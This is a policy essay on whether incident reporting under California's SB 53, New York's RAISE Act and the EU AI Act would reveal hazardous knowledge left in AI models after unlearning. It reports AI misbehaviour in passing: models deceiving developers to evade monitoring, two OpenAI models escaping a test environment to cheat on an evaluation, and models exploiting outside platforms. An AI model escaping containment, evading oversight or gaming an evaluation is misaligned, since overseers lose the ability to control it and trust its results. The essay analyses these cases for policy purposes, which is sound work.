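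Even a long record of failures is less reassuring than it seems. If n attempts have all failed, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/n, which would mean an average of three successes in the next n attempts, however large n is. For example, if all 100 attempts over the past ten years failed, that record would not rule out an average of three successes in the next 100.

The formula also assumes that somebody would recognise every success and connect it to the model. If investigators would make that connection only half the time, the bound doubles to 6/n. The attempts must also be independent, which they are not if several people follow the same bad instructions. Above all, nobody knows n. Police and intelligence agencies know of some serious attempts, but people who give up early may never come to their attention.

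The absence of attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe, and almost no evidence that its developer removed the hazardous knowledge it claimed to remove. An attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed more than a dozen people, but its biological attacks failed. Every attacker who used a model could likewise fail for some other reason, even if the model still held all the knowledge that its developer claimed to have removed.

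### Finding out which model was involved

Investigators can sometimes establish that an attacker used a chatbot. After a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025, police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said its answers contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity. In this case, the police had a known suspect and his devices, and OpenAI had records.

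An accident report is much weaker evidence without a record of the conversation. In 2025 doctors in Seattle described a man who had poisoned himself by replacing table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He survived and told them what he had done, but they could not obtain the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it mentioned bromide, which made his account plausible, but a model can answer the same question differently on another day.

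Tracing is even harder with an open-weight model, because someone who downloads the weights can run them on a private computer and the developer receives no record of the questions. The user can delete the conversation, or retrain the model so that its digital fingerprint no longer matches the published version. Even if the police find the model on a laptop, they may not know whether its owner asked it anything relevant.

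Even a complete conversation may not show whether unlearning failed, because many AI products search the web while answering and users can paste in their own documents. An investigator would have to show that the dangerous part of the answer came from the model's weights, probably best by running a recovery test on the same version of the model. The incident would therefore mainly help the investigator identify which model to test.

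### What developers must report

California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents. A developer that finds hazardous knowledge left in a model before anyone is hurt would not have to report it as an incident under any of the three laws.

| Law | Deadline | Must there be harm? | Is residual knowledge alone a reportable incident? |
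|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, except for one kind of deception by a model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Yes, with the same exception | No |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident | Yes, or a serious cybersecurity breach | No |

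The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, death or injury after the developer loses control of the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. The fourth requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. However, a model can store weapons knowledge without deceiving anyone.

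The law has another gap because it counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model helped someone poison ten people, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized and that it had nothing to report.

Other duties might still reveal hazardous knowledge left in a model. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A developer could also break the ban on misleading statements if its own test had recovered the knowledge and it kept claiming that the knowledge had been removed. But if it discovered the problem after release and said nothing more about it, the duty to report incidents would not require it to tell the state.

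The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's four definitions almost word for word. The main difference is New York's shorter deadline, which Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists among the law's marked departures from California's. New York's deadline also starts running once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot easily gain time by postponing its conclusion.

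Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report such incidents without undue delay. The voluntary code of practice gives them ten days to report a death, for example, and 15 to report serious harm to health, according to the law firm act legal's guide, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

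The European code defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, but its list of required information mentions near misses only as patterns that may be connected to a serious incident. However, developers that sign the code must keep detailed descriptions of their model evaluations, including the results, and give them to the AI Office on request, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. An official who asked for every recovery test could therefore learn of a successful one before anyone was hurt.

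The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 involved two OpenAI models that had escaped a secure testing environment, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. California said the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53 (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). The state's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), so a company can face legal action over an incident that SB 53 did not require it to report.

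OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training or evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thought the request might also hold back competitors. In November the state government recommended broader incident reporting and mandatory independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but these recommendations are not yet law.

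The public will learn little from the reports. California and New York exempt them from public records requests and will publish only anonymised summaries. These will appear yearly, from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. A summary with no weapons incidents could mean that none occurred, that nobody traced one to a model, or that none met the definition. Members of the public can also report incidents, but officials are not obliged to review those reports.

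### Near misses as a substitute

Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and other aviation workers so that hazards can be found before they cause crashes. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly. AI has no equivalent on that scale, but some records exist of AI incidents that did not end in disaster.

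Voluntary databases are the easiest to consult. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor both rely heavily on news reports, so they are useful for studying problems that have become public but will rarely include an alarming answer that only the user and the developer saw.

Developers can see much more, because they can scan the requests sent to their online services. But a count of flagged requests is hard to interpret. Suppose users send a billion requests in a week, including 100 from people seriously seeking a weapon. If the filter catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless requests, it will raise about 100,000 false alarms, more than 1,100 for every serious request it catches. These figures are invented, but whenever serious requests are this rare, most flagged requests will be false alarms. The count would also change if the developer adjusted the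 filter, even if users' intentions stayed the same.

Counting refusals doesn't show whether knowledge was removed, since a model that refuses may still store the answer. The most informative near miss would be a correct, detailed answer from a model that was supposed to have lost that knowledge. To find one, a developer could have experts review a sample of its model's answers on the topic, including those that no filter flagged, and compare them with the removed documents. Finding one would refute the claim of removal without anyone being harmed, but developers could do this only for models they run themselves.

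### What the 2025 and 2026 records contain

The misuse reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025 were mostly about hacking, fraud and propaganda. In one case, a criminal used Anthropic's Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. None of the reports described a completed biological or chemical attack.

Concern about biology came mainly from tests. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI took similar precautions over biology with its ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company had reported an attack when it acted.

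The best-documented incidents of 2026 again involve computers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, cites models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to databases as examples of risks that were once hypothetical. The Governor of California's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

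Biological and chemical misuse may be absent from these examples because it is rare, or because it is harder to notice than a break-in at a website. Developers also have a reason to leave weapons cases out of public reports, since a description could show others what to try, and outsiders cannot count the cases left out. Published reports show that AI-assisted hacking happens often enough to document, but the extent of biological and chemical misuse remains unknown.

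### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

Some policymakers would rather wait until harm occurs before imposing strict rules. Predictions about new technology are often wrong, and a rule written too early may target the wrong danger and then be hard to repeal. Strict filters also have an immediate drawback, since they can block legitimate questions from students and vaccine researchers. If materials and laboratory skill are the real obstacles to making a weapon, removing knowledge from models may achieve little. Actual incidents would show which obstacles matter.

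The usual objection to relying on accident reports is that the first clear signal could be a catastrophe. Regulators could learn from ruptured PIP breast implants because each rupture injured one woman, and most led to an operation she survived. The evidence that persuaded the FAA to ground the 737 MAX came from a second crash, which killed 157 people. A successful biological attack could kill far more people, and if the attacker had used an open-weight model, nobody could recall the copies.

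This reply is right about the danger of waiting, but it could justify almost any restriction, because nobody can prove that a catastrophe will not happen. Ziosi and colleagues call the choice between acting too early and too late an "evidence dilemma", and see SB 53 as a way to ease it by producing more evidence. SB 53's incident reports will provide little evidence about weapons knowledge until someone is hurt.

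The two positions are further apart on bans than on tests. Banning a whole class of open-weight models would sacrifice a lot for little benefit if the danger turned out to be small, so it is reasonable to ask for strong evidence first. A recovery test is much less burdensome, and it can show that a model still holds the knowledge before anyone misuses it. A legal duty to report successful recovery tests would warn regulators early without requiring them to agree on how likely an attack is.
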